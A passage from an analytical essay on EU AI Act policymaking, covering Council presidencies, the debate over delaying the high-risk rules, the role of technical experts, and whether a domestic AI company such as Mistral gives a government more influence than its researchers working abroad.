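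A presidency can also keep an idea under discussion. Standerski had hoped that Denmark, which took over from Poland in July 2025, would continue the debate. The Danish digital minister was still arguing for a pause in October, as Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* reported. In December, after the Commission published its proposal, Denmark asked the other governments to choose between flexible dates, fixed dates and other solutions. Its paper, the Council of the EU's *Presidency discussion note for the AGS on 15 December* (2025), was meant to help Cyprus write the first draft.

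Poland's presidency ended almost five months before there was a proposal to amend, so Poland could start a discussion but not write the compromises. The 27 members each hold the presidency for six months, so a country's turn comes about once every thirteen and a half years, and Poland cannot plan to have it again when the next important AI law comes up.

### What experts can do that votes cannot

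A government with enough votes can reject a text, but writing a workable one takes expertise. Negotiators needed people who knew how developers train models to design the computation threshold in the original Act, for example. In 2023 Parliament wanted duties for all general-purpose models, while the three governments wanted none. A developer can calculate how much computation a training run uses before releasing the model, so a threshold let negotiators regulate GPT-4 strictly while sparing the smaller models Mistral was making.

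Experts also help decide how regulators apply the rules. Chris Canal, whose company tests AI models, worked with the EU and British governments on their approaches. In Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*, he said that researchers start with a specific threat, such as a biological weapon, and measure how much AI would help an attacker. He also said that several British officials he worked with had left at short notice for jobs at OpenAI.

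A law can also change because expert work hasn't been done. The best argument for delaying the high-risk rules was that the technical standards were late. If the committees writing them had finished on time, it would have been much harder for Poland, Denmark and the Commission to justify a delay. Standerski himself worried that postponing the rules would give companies a reason to slow their work on the standards. A Polish engineer on a standards committee could plausibly have done more to keep the AI Act on schedule than one at OpenAI.

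Experts still need someone with a vote to adopt their wording. Hungary's argument about sandboxes was sensible, but it became law because Cyprus put it in a draft and Parliament accepted most of it.

### Does a company at home matter more than researchers abroad?

The 2023 dispute seems to suggest that a domestic company influences a government's position on EU AI law more than researchers working abroad do. France backed a company with 22 employees. Poland had Zaremba and Pachocki at OpenAI, but accounts of the dispute do not describe Poland as a leader on either side. A domestic company can ask its own government for a particular change and promise jobs and tax revenue in return. Researchers abroad work for a company with its own interests, and OpenAI's chief executive travelled to Europe to lobby for those interests.

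The comparison is unfair, though, because France has almost twice Poland's share of the EU population and Germany has more than twice. Italy joined them without having a well-known AI company, and Spain obtained its ban without one. Germany's machinery exemption helped manufacturers, not model developers. These cases fit the view that votes and an organised industry matter more than having an AI lab, although a lab can be part of that industry.

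A useful test would compare two countries with similar voting shares, only one of which had a company like Mistral. Spain and Poland are fairly close in size, but neither has one. If Poland produced a successful model developer and its government then began winning arguments over AI law that it used to lose, that would be good evidence that a domestic company gives a government influence.

Even then, it might be impossible to separate the company from the researchers. Mensch had worked at Google DeepMind before he co-founded Mistral, and his two scientific co-founders came from Meta. The French company therefore grew out of experience its founders had gained at American companies.
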